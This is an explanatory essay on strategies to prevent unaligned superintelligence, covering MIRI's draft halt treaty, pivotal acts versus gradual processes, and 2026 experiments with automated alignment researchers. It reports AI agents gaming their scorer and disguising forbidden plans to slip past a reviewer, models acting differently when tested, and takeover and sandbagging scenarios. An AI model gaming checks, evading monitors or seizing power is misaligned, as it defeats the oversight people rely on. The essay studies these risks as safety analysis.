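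How governments handle gain-of-function research is a good test of whether they act sensibly about dangerous research in general, but a weaker test of whether they could stop ASI. A small laboratory can alter a virus, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Politicians who dislike gain-of-function research also rarely think that it will kill everyone, themselves included. They might act differently if they believed that about ASI, although getting them to believe it is a large part of the problem.

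An engineer in the discussion was surprised that people on LessWrong criticized regulation as unrealistic but were easier on pivotal acts. In the hardware projects this engineer had worked on, thinking of the solution was probably less than 1% of the effort. A superhuman AI might design a machine in an afternoon, but its owners would still need permits, a factory and contractors. They would wait 12 to 15 weeks for standard parts, or more than a year for some of them during a chip shortage. The machine also wouldn't work the first time. Competitors would notice the project long before the machine worked, and by then the government might have seized it.

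A strong enough AI may find ways around some of these delays. Still, the engineer is right that Yudkowsky's challenge applies to both sides, since nobody has banned gain-of-function research to his satisfaction or performed a pivotal act with an AI.

### How MIRI came to favour a halt

In 2023, MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that policy and communications would likely rank above research from then on. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

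The words "relatively speaking" explain how Yudkowsky could mock Critch's proposal in 2022 and support a worldwide halt soon afterwards. The technical route looked even worse to him, so he could support a halt without deciding that governments were wiser than he had thought.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds an ASI with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die, however good the builder's intentions. So they would not exempt a careful laboratory. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that the AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, have to be shut down first and that people can argue afterwards about what to do next.

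Two months after the book called for a halt, MIRI's Technical Governance Team described one in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. The team doesn't expect governments to sign it soon, but wants a text ready in case they suddenly become frightened enough to want one.

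### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause would gain only about six months if China didn't join, because the nearest Chinese company would then catch up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The two governments would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would handle day-to-day inspection.

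The first measure limits training. The draft counts the arithmetic operations that a computer performs during a training run, known as FLOP.

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³ operations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and about thirty had passed that level by 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one of that size. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors on the site would both have to approve it, and the technical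 body could pause the run if it found something alarming.

Enforcing such limits requires knowing where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much computing power. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

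The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to break. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore cheat on a small scale, but serious cheating would take years.

Inspectors would then check what the chips in the monitored facilities were doing, especially whether they were running existing models or training new ones. At first, this would require people with physical access to the machines. Tamper-proof devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, but somebody has to develop them first. Any facility whose activity inspectors couldn't verify would have to close.

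The most controversial measure restricts research. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After two years of unrestricted research, a cluster that had needed two years for a forbidden training run could produce an equally capable model in about twelve weeks. After four years, it would need nine days. A single discovery can also cause a jump, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, did when it cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. The draft would therefore ban or control work on more efficient training, on better AI chips, and on training models across scattered computers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and that interviews and protected whistleblowers could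 therefore reveal much of their work.

Enforcement would start with questions, which a government would have five days to answer. Sanctions and visa bans would come next, and the last resort would be cyber or military action against the facility trying to build an ASI. Whoever used force would have to explain it publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped. A country could leave the agreement after a year's notice, and during that year the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build an ASI.

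### What the agreement assumes

Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then. They assumed that the most capable AIs still required enormous amounts of computing, and that nobody had yet trained one that was dangerous merely to run. If someone had, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. They also wanted the halt to begin before any AI could automate AI research. Models have improved a good deal since then, and each year of delay also adds more chips that inspectors would have to find.

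The agreement leaves existing chips in use, so a country that decided to break it openly might need little time to build an ASI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it lets people keep the AI they have, and they admit they may not have found the best balance.

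Their precedents show that countries can accept inspections, but not that inspections would be enough. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Three or four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but on MIRI's view a single failure with ASI would end humanity. Scher and colleagues also mention the ban on blinding laser weapons, a precedent for outlawing a technology in advance. But armies gave up very little under that ban, whereas this one would require the two strongest countries to give up the technology they most want.

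Enforcement also has a gap, because the Executive Council decides by consensus and the United States or China could therefore block any ruling against itself. Each would have to rely on its own spies to detect cheating by the other, and on the threat of leaving the agreement or attacking to deter it. Nuclear arms control between the superpowers worked in much the same way, so this may be unavoidable. But the agreement then depends on both governments continuing to believe that ASI would kill them too. A government that came to think it could align an ASI would have a strong reason to cheat.

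Many people would also object to a body that tracks computers and interviews scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because a private company that aligned an ASI might put one to ten people in control of it. They also list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the end of America's technological lead.

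### Politics at the end of 2026

MIRI expects that the two countries would adopt the agreement in stages. They might first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. Then they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other about large training runs. They would only then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

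Some of the early steps resemble what governments did in 2026. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because Trump and his officials now call all AI "super intelligence". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but limiting training isn't among the aims.

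The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump told the other leaders at the same summit that the United States opposed, and wouldn't allow, "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that people had to watch it carefully. A government with that position can talk to China about accidents, but it can't sign anything like MIRI's draft.

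At home, Trump has relied on promises from AI companies. The heads of the largest ones told him at a White House lunch that they would "self-police" their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. This followed reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused havoc on the internet. If Yudkowsky is right that the technology spreads to people who haven't made that promise, voluntary restraint would at best delay ASI.

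Several of these executives want government oversight in addition to promises. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Trump's resistance to such oversight puts him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. But the executives aren't asking for a permanent ban. OpenAI, for example, has described limits on AI's intelligence that would rise gradually as safety techniques improved.

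The bill that Cappelletti describes would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, with the support of some current employees of AI companies. It would ban ASI permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison. An American law would stop only American developers, so the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against ASI.

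Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities. In November, the Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill's prospects have improved, but probably not by much, because many Democrats haven't endorsed it and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

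The halt does not exist, and neither of the two governments it depends on is proposing one. But a bill to ban ASI and a direct US-China channel for AI accidents would both have seemed far-fetched when Yudkowsky replied to Critch in 2022. Politics has moved faster than he expected, though still much more slowly than MIRI thinks necessary.

### Knowing what to ban

A halt requires much less understanding of AI than alignment does, because governments can set a cautious limit on computing. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low, and their draft treats anyone who exceeds it without permission as trying to build an ASI. People lose some useful AIs if the limit is lower than it needs to be, but they may lose everything if it is too high. An official who understands this difference can choose a sensible limit without being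 able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Some decisions still require that ability. The draft allows exceptions for specialised AIs, for instance in medicine, so somebody has to judge whether a powerful model of human biology is limited to biology. Somebody also has to decide which research brings ASI closer. Alignment research may do this too, since a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for difficult projects. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty.

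The technical body would test new models in secret and adjust the limits based on the results. This should work for models too weak to hide anything, but it works less well for models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which are the ones inspectors would most need to recognise.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence has a related problem. Their summary includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. A court would have to decide how broad the range must be, and companies would dispute the tests. A limit on computing would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

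### Knowing when to resume

Ending the halt safely would take far more understanding than starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and there is a consensus that their methods would work on an ASI. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the first ASI.

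But researchers could build up that record only on models below the limit. If Yudkowsky is right that lessons from weak AIs mostly don't carry over to a superintelligence, researchers could succeed for decades, agree on a method, and still be wrong on the first critical try. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end.

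This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to make people smarter. *If Anyone Builds It* compares present-day researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were about to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do something is a different state of mind from only thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell which state they were in. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most scientists can't either, until an experiment proves them wrong. Usually that does no great harm, because one alchemist's mistake doesn't kill everybody else.

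Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more capable than him would notice when they were rationalising and would stop expecting things to work when they won't. They would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in an unfamiliar field.

The plan's great advantage over asking an AI to solve alignment is that people already have roughly human motives, and somewhat smarter people would have the same kind of brain and emotions. A small group of geniuses might still seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares think society could manage this danger by choosing visibly kind people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. That sounds rather optimistic about institutions, given what Yudkowsky has said about governments, but it is surely an easier problem than trusting an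 alien mind.

Nobody knows yet whether biological enhancement of human intelligence would work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that several biotechnology researchers have told them about promising approaches, and that specialised AI might speed up the work, but they remain very uncertain. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* works at a company that is trying to make many genetic edits at once, in embryos or in adults, and reports slow but significant progress. The participant still thinks that smart people working on alignment now are the most likely to solve it, and worries that the world could pause AI development without anyone having a plan for using the time.

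If the enhancement worked, the new researchers would one day announce that they knew how to align an ASI, and everyone else would have to decide whether to believe them without being able to follow all their reasoning. People could first test the researchers' judgement on other questions. If the researchers had predicted the results of hundreds of difficult experiments in physics and biology, and had been right about as often as they said they would be, that would be some reason to trust them. It would be better evidence than anyone has about an AI's honesty, since the researchers would have no special reason to deceive. But it would come from fields in which people can survive a mistake, which may not be true of aligning an ASI.

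Yudkowsky and Soares think AI development has to halt before human intelligence enhancement can help. Even people smarter than Einstein would probably need years or decades to solve alignment, and couldn't beat an industry willing to build an unaligned ASI in six years. The halt would have to last while children grow up or adults undergo treatments that don't exist yet.

The governments might not be able to wait for the researchers to finish. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build an ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. If they chose to build one, they would have to rely on whatever alignment methods existed by then.

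## Many gradual steps instead of one act

A pivotal act and a halt enforced by governments would both stop the race to superintelligence. Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone has to stop it all at once. They think many modest improvements could together make the world safe, even if none of them was decisive. If they are right, nobody needs to perform a pivotal act or know how much alignment it would require.

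### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano gives the best-known version of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, including that powerful AIs have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He also thinks AI could go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it completely within a few years, or even months.

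But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AIs can reduce the danger from unaligned ones a little at a time. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls "free energy", the openings that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, an unaligned AI might get rich quickly in a market where nobody else uses AI, or take over unsecured computers. It would gain much less if aligned AIs were already trading in that market and had secured the computers.

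Most of this work would be ordinary. A LessWrong user who often disagrees with Yudkowsky about this wants AIs to run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned AIs could, so that people could compete with a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. These AIs would also help negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories, make policy and forecast new risks.

This depends on AIs becoming useful before they become catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects them to suggest ideas, find problems and propose repairs well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by then they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He doubts Yudkowsky's frequent scenario of an AI that hides its abilities until it can strike, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that training discourages holding back. He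 therefore expects people to see AIs do only slightly less impressive things before anyone has one that can design nanotechnology. He admits that faster research doesn't guarantee success, since AIs may fail at alignment just as people have.

Christiano also argues that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives human survival. MIRI has since moved closer to Christiano on this point and now puts its hopes in governments, though it has become no more optimistic about alignment.

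### Whether small improvements add up

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act excludes a project that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. But twenty such projects together could matter as much as one that raises it by twenty percentage points. One critic complains that the definition stops people from considering, say, a process that has an 80% chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

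The best reason for the strict definition is that the danger has to end at some point. Many plans sound helpful but wouldn't end it even if people carried out all of them. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% this year. If many small improvements cut it to 1% a year and it stays there, humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years. If the improvements instead halve the risk every year, the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is about 81%. These figures are invented, but they show that gradual improvements can be enough if they keep coming.

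A reader of Christiano's post compared this to "escape velocity" in life extension, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's lives every year. The reader thought its success would depend largely on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, nobody has time for the second halving, and a good outcome probably requires something more like a pivotal act.

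Another participant in these debates prefers to talk about an "AI defence system", which leaves open whether the defence is one act or many. This seems a better term for what most people want, but such a system would still need AIs that were both aligned and capable enough to defend people.

### The harm in planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. In the first of two posts in 2022, he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily with violence. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions wouldn't want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If they got a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, and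 might do something rash.

Rivals who heard about the plan would have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they would try to build AGI first. The institution's managers should be nervous too. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch points out that developers willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day take the AGI and use it against their employer.

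Critch agrees with advocates of a pivotal act that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets careless projects continue, one of them probably will. But he doesn't think the first careful company therefore has to stop the others itself. The company will probably have AIs with surprising abilities long before it has an AGI, and it can show them to influential people who didn't believe such things were possible. Those people can then help to regulate AI. By the end of 2026, AIs had surprised a lot of influential people, sometimes by causing damage. A bill to ban ASI and talks between the United States and China followed, but no limits on training.

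The second post distinguishes a result from the way people achieve it. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of emergency devices can shut down any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it. He thinks a process is safer, because the world doesn't change all at once, and more practical, because nobody has to fear that one group is about to change everything.

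A commenter on the first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which the more a plan has of one, the less it needs of the other. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need political support, and somebody who already ruled the world wouldn't need an AI, but realistic plans need some of both. A pivotal process might therefore need less powerful AIs than a pivotal act, and weaker AIs are easier to align.

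### What the immune system would have to know

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would operate the emergency devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Critch had offered the proposal as an example and asked readers not to worry yet about whether it would work, so gaps in it don't refute him. But we can't compare an act with a process until someone describes the process in similar detail. The most detailed description so far is probably the draft treaty from MIRI's own researchers, which relies on governments, inspectors and chip makers.

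Critch's immune system would also require more knowledge of alignment than the treaty does, because it would have to recognise a rogue AI. A commenter argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down far too many computers or miss rogue AIs. A precise detector would either have to be right from the start about a very difficult problem or need updates, and a rogue AI could attack the people and software that produce them.

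An engineer in the discussion explained how to protect such a system against intruders. Small computers could inspect the traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a central machine that accepted no other input, and a person could review each alert before anyone acted on it. But even a system that nobody could hack might fail to notice a rogue AI. The engineer also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. People would therefore need a way to tell an aligned AI from an unaligned one, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

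Another commenter thought it hardly matters whether a company plans a pivotal act or a process, because once the company has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk it out of a mistake. This argument requires an AGI that people can trust with the most important decision in history. It also doesn't address the harm that worries Critch most, which happens earlier, while the companies are still racing.

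### Bensinger's defence

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to discouraging people from considering pivotal acts. He argued that even if there were only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary, nobody would be ready for it if the subject had become too shameful to discuss. He would rather have people talk about it openly for decades than rush into a plan at the last minute.

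He also worried that proposals for processes would become too complicated for anyone to find their flaws, and that committees would slow down projects that might otherwise succeed. Any time a careful developer spends getting agreement reduces its lead over careless ones. Another comment under Critch's post made a related point about the word "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by banning tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less dangerous itself but leave the world in more danger.

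Bensinger's own example is less destructive than burning GPUs. He would use AGI to upload the best thinkers and run thousands of very fast copies of them, who could monitor AI projects and intervene only where necessary.

Bensinger and Critch are partly talking about different things. A person could accept both Bensinger's case for discussing pivotal acts openly and Critch's case against companies intending to carry them out, because researchers can study such acts without any company planning one. In practice, study and planning may be hard to keep apart, since people who have spent years thinking about pivotal acts may go on to work at AI companies.

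Bensinger put the chance that processes will save the future, if anything does, at about 2–5%. The critic who complained about the strict definition gave planned pivotal acts almost exactly the same chance. The critic suspected that Bensinger and others at MIRI start with a strong intuition that intelligence comes in jumps and then find arguments for it. Bensinger denied holding any general view about jumps. He expects AGI to be a sudden change because it is an invention, which either works or doesn't, and because the thinking that makes somebody good at physics also helps with chemistry and biology.

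### A "wrong-way reduction"

In another discussion on LessWrong, a critic called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. In the critic's view, people have replaced the messy problem of making AI safer with the tidy problem of finding one act that settles the matter. They can invent vivid stories about such an act, but the critic thinks finding one is more difficult.

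The critic used a nuclear power station as a comparison. Engineers make it safe by improving many parts and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't cause the next. Heroic firefighters might save it in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from these measures. The critic also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years.

Bensinger answered that AGI is new, so history says little about it. In his view, a tidy problem makes the difficulties easier to see, whereas people who stay vague can feel hopeful without having to make a plan. He saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. The critic thought such paths existed. As AIs become more powerful, developers will want some kinds of alignment because an AI that does what they intend is a better product. But the critic didn't claim this would be enough.

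The comparison with a power station is weaker than it looks, because an AI company can't add layers of defence to its competitors' systems. If any one station could destroy the world, building most of them well wouldn't be enough. Still, Yudkowsky now thinks that even the alignment needed for a pivotal act is too hard for present-day researchers, so at least for MIRI, the problem has turned out to be as hard as the critic expected.

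### Alignment in instalments

Each of Christiano's gradual improvements relies on *aligned* AIs, so his approach doesn't avoid the alignment problem. It divides the problem into instalments:

1. People align a first generation of AIs that they can still check for themselves.
2. These AIs help people to design, train and test a slightly more capable second generation.
3. People and the first generation together make sure that the second is trustworthy enough to help with a third.
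4. They repeat this until some generation can help them achieve full alignment, or until their defences are so good that a careless developer no longer endangers everyone.

Having each generation of AI help align the next resembles a proof by induction. If a statement is true of the number 1, and its truth for any whole number makes it true for the next, it is true of all positive whole numbers. Here the statement is that a generation is trustworthy enough to help align its successor, but developers can't be certain of each step as mathematicians can. Suppose the chain has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If any failure is fatal, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of working. If people notice and repair nine failures out of ten, that rises to about 95%. Getting good at noticing failures may therefore help more than getting slightly better at preventing them.

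The first generations need less than minimal alignment, because they are too weak to kill everyone if something goes wrong. Eventually, though, the developers will build a generation that could kill everyone, and that one must still meet at least the minimal standard. The gradual approach gives developers better help in meeting that standard, because they can use AIs almost as capable as the one they have to align.

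Christiano thinks this requires no sudden leap, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases. He sees two main ways their supervision could fail. The developers may misjudge the AI's behaviour, or the AI may behave well during training only because doing so serves another goal, which it pursues later. AIs that help with supervision are mainly meant to solve the first problem.

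### Where Yudkowsky expects the chain to break

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect one of these steps to fail. In item 10, he argues that once AIs become dangerous, developers can no longer rely on correcting them after they do something wrong, as they could with weaker ones, because they can't let an AI kill or deceive its operators and then train it not to. So whatever makes the AI behave well must come from training at a safe level of capability and still work at a dangerous one. In MIRI's edition of the essay, he says that an AI much smarter than people could probably be dangerous even if it only wrote text for them to read.

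AIs that supervise other AIs face the same difficulty. The supervisors would eventually have to judge complicated and dangerous plans for protecting the world, and nobody could have trained them on real examples of such plans.

According to item 12, becoming more intelligent is itself a drastic change in an AI's situation. The AI gains new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem that its developers fixed in one generation may return in a later one.

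Developers could try to produce later problems early, in a laboratory. According to item 13, they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems. Item 14 adds that the operators will also be in an unfamiliar situation, because their experience will come from systems that couldn't kill them. Their methods may fail just when the AI changes.

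Christiano replies that developers can study deception, Yudkowsky's main example in item 13, before any AI is good enough at it to be deadly. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of any later problems, but if they solve it, they can study those problems with AIs that aren't deceiving them. So although deception hides other problems, this doesn't make the whole task much harder than solving deception and then the rest. The argument is good as long as the later problems appear one at a time.

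In item 15, Yudkowsky says the steps may not stay small, and he uses human evolution as an example. People didn't break with natural selection's "goal" of leaving many descendants as soon as they took up farming, which he puts about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Contraception and many other changes came near the end, much too fast for natural selection to react. If AI's abilities jump in the same way, a step to the next generation that was supposed to be small could be as large as ten steps.

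Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can shape AIs deliberately. If people had been bred for friendliness and obedience, he thinks, they would probably be friendly and obedient across the present range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond those of present humans. That would be enough to produce excellent alignment researchers, though perhaps not a trustworthy superintelligence.

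Even if AIs become more capable gradually, their behaviour can change suddenly. An AI may behave well because it would lose if it tried to seize power. If a slightly more capable successor would win, that reason for behaving well disappears. The gradual approach therefore needs AIs that behave well for some other reason, and people have to know this before they take the step to an AI that would win.

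### Tests of AI alignment researchers

In 2026, researchers began to test how well AIs can help align other AIs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an automated agent that reduced problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help.

An experiment in April more closely resembled the step from one generation of AIs to the next. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AIs that help to develop their successors can also help alignment research keep up. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar,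 2026) reports that human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The AIs reached 97% in five days, after 800 hours of research that cost $18,000. But calculating these scores required the correct answers, which nobody will have for questions that only a superintelligence can answer.

The most thorough test is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which covers ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and making up facts. The researchers chose a small open-weight model for each behaviour. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

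The agents first surveyed earlier research. Each agent then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code, and the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to use test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

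For each test, the score was

*share of the gap closed = (result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before).*

A model that improved from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap to 100%. For each problem, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving on two tests and ignoring a third.

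The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved the models' results on tests the agents had never seen, and improved most results in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

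For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

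The contest favored the agents, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. It also reports that the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest having people choose the tests, AIs search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

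### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Most of these experiments used a strong AI to improve much weaker ones, but the gradual approach requires weaker AIs to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap across the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

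This is the best evidence so far that one generation can help align the next, and the winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the step was very small, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet 5 didn't start from nothing. The released model's training also had to address far more than these ten problems.

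An earlier edition of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those people already know how to measure. That restriction is the most important limit on what the study can show. People can tell whether a small model has given in to a user's false opinion because they know the right answer, but they have no such check on whether a system smarter than they are has given them honest advice about something they don't understand.

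Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for safety. They cite other researchers' argument that automated alignment research is dangerous when success is hard to judge, because the AI's mistakes may mislead the people checking its work. They also point out that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. Yudkowsky expects these failures from more capable systems.

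A monitor found that the AI agents doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. The monitor could catch this partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more deceptive AI might cheat without leaving such evidence, and the next generation of AI would then learn from its work.

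Even with current models, developers don't always notice serious problems before release. After cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It couldn't identify a single root cause, though it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time. It has since added tests for the behaviour in question. Developers can learn from a failure, as Christiano expects, but in this case they could do so only because the failure wasn't fatal.

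The gradual approach may also become slower as AIs improve. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to test. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI works on something for days, so researchers would need many long trials to study them. Progress in capabilities might then outpace progress in alignment, because improvements in capability are easier to see. A careful developer would have to wait before building each new generation, and would need its competitors to wait too.

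## How much time an act would buy, and for what

A pivotal act is supposed to make careless developers wait. The benefit depends on how long they wait and what people finish in the meantime.

### A delay or a suspension

Yudkowsky counts burning all GPUs as pivotal only if the machines that do it also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. In 2021 he said this would suspend AGI development indefinitely "pending an unlock", and he contrasted it with a "brief spasmodic costly delay".

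A delay ends when other people have repaired the damage, even if nobody has learned to align an ASI by then, whereas a suspension ends when whoever controls it decides to lift it. A suspension could still be shorter than a delay if they lost control of it after a month.

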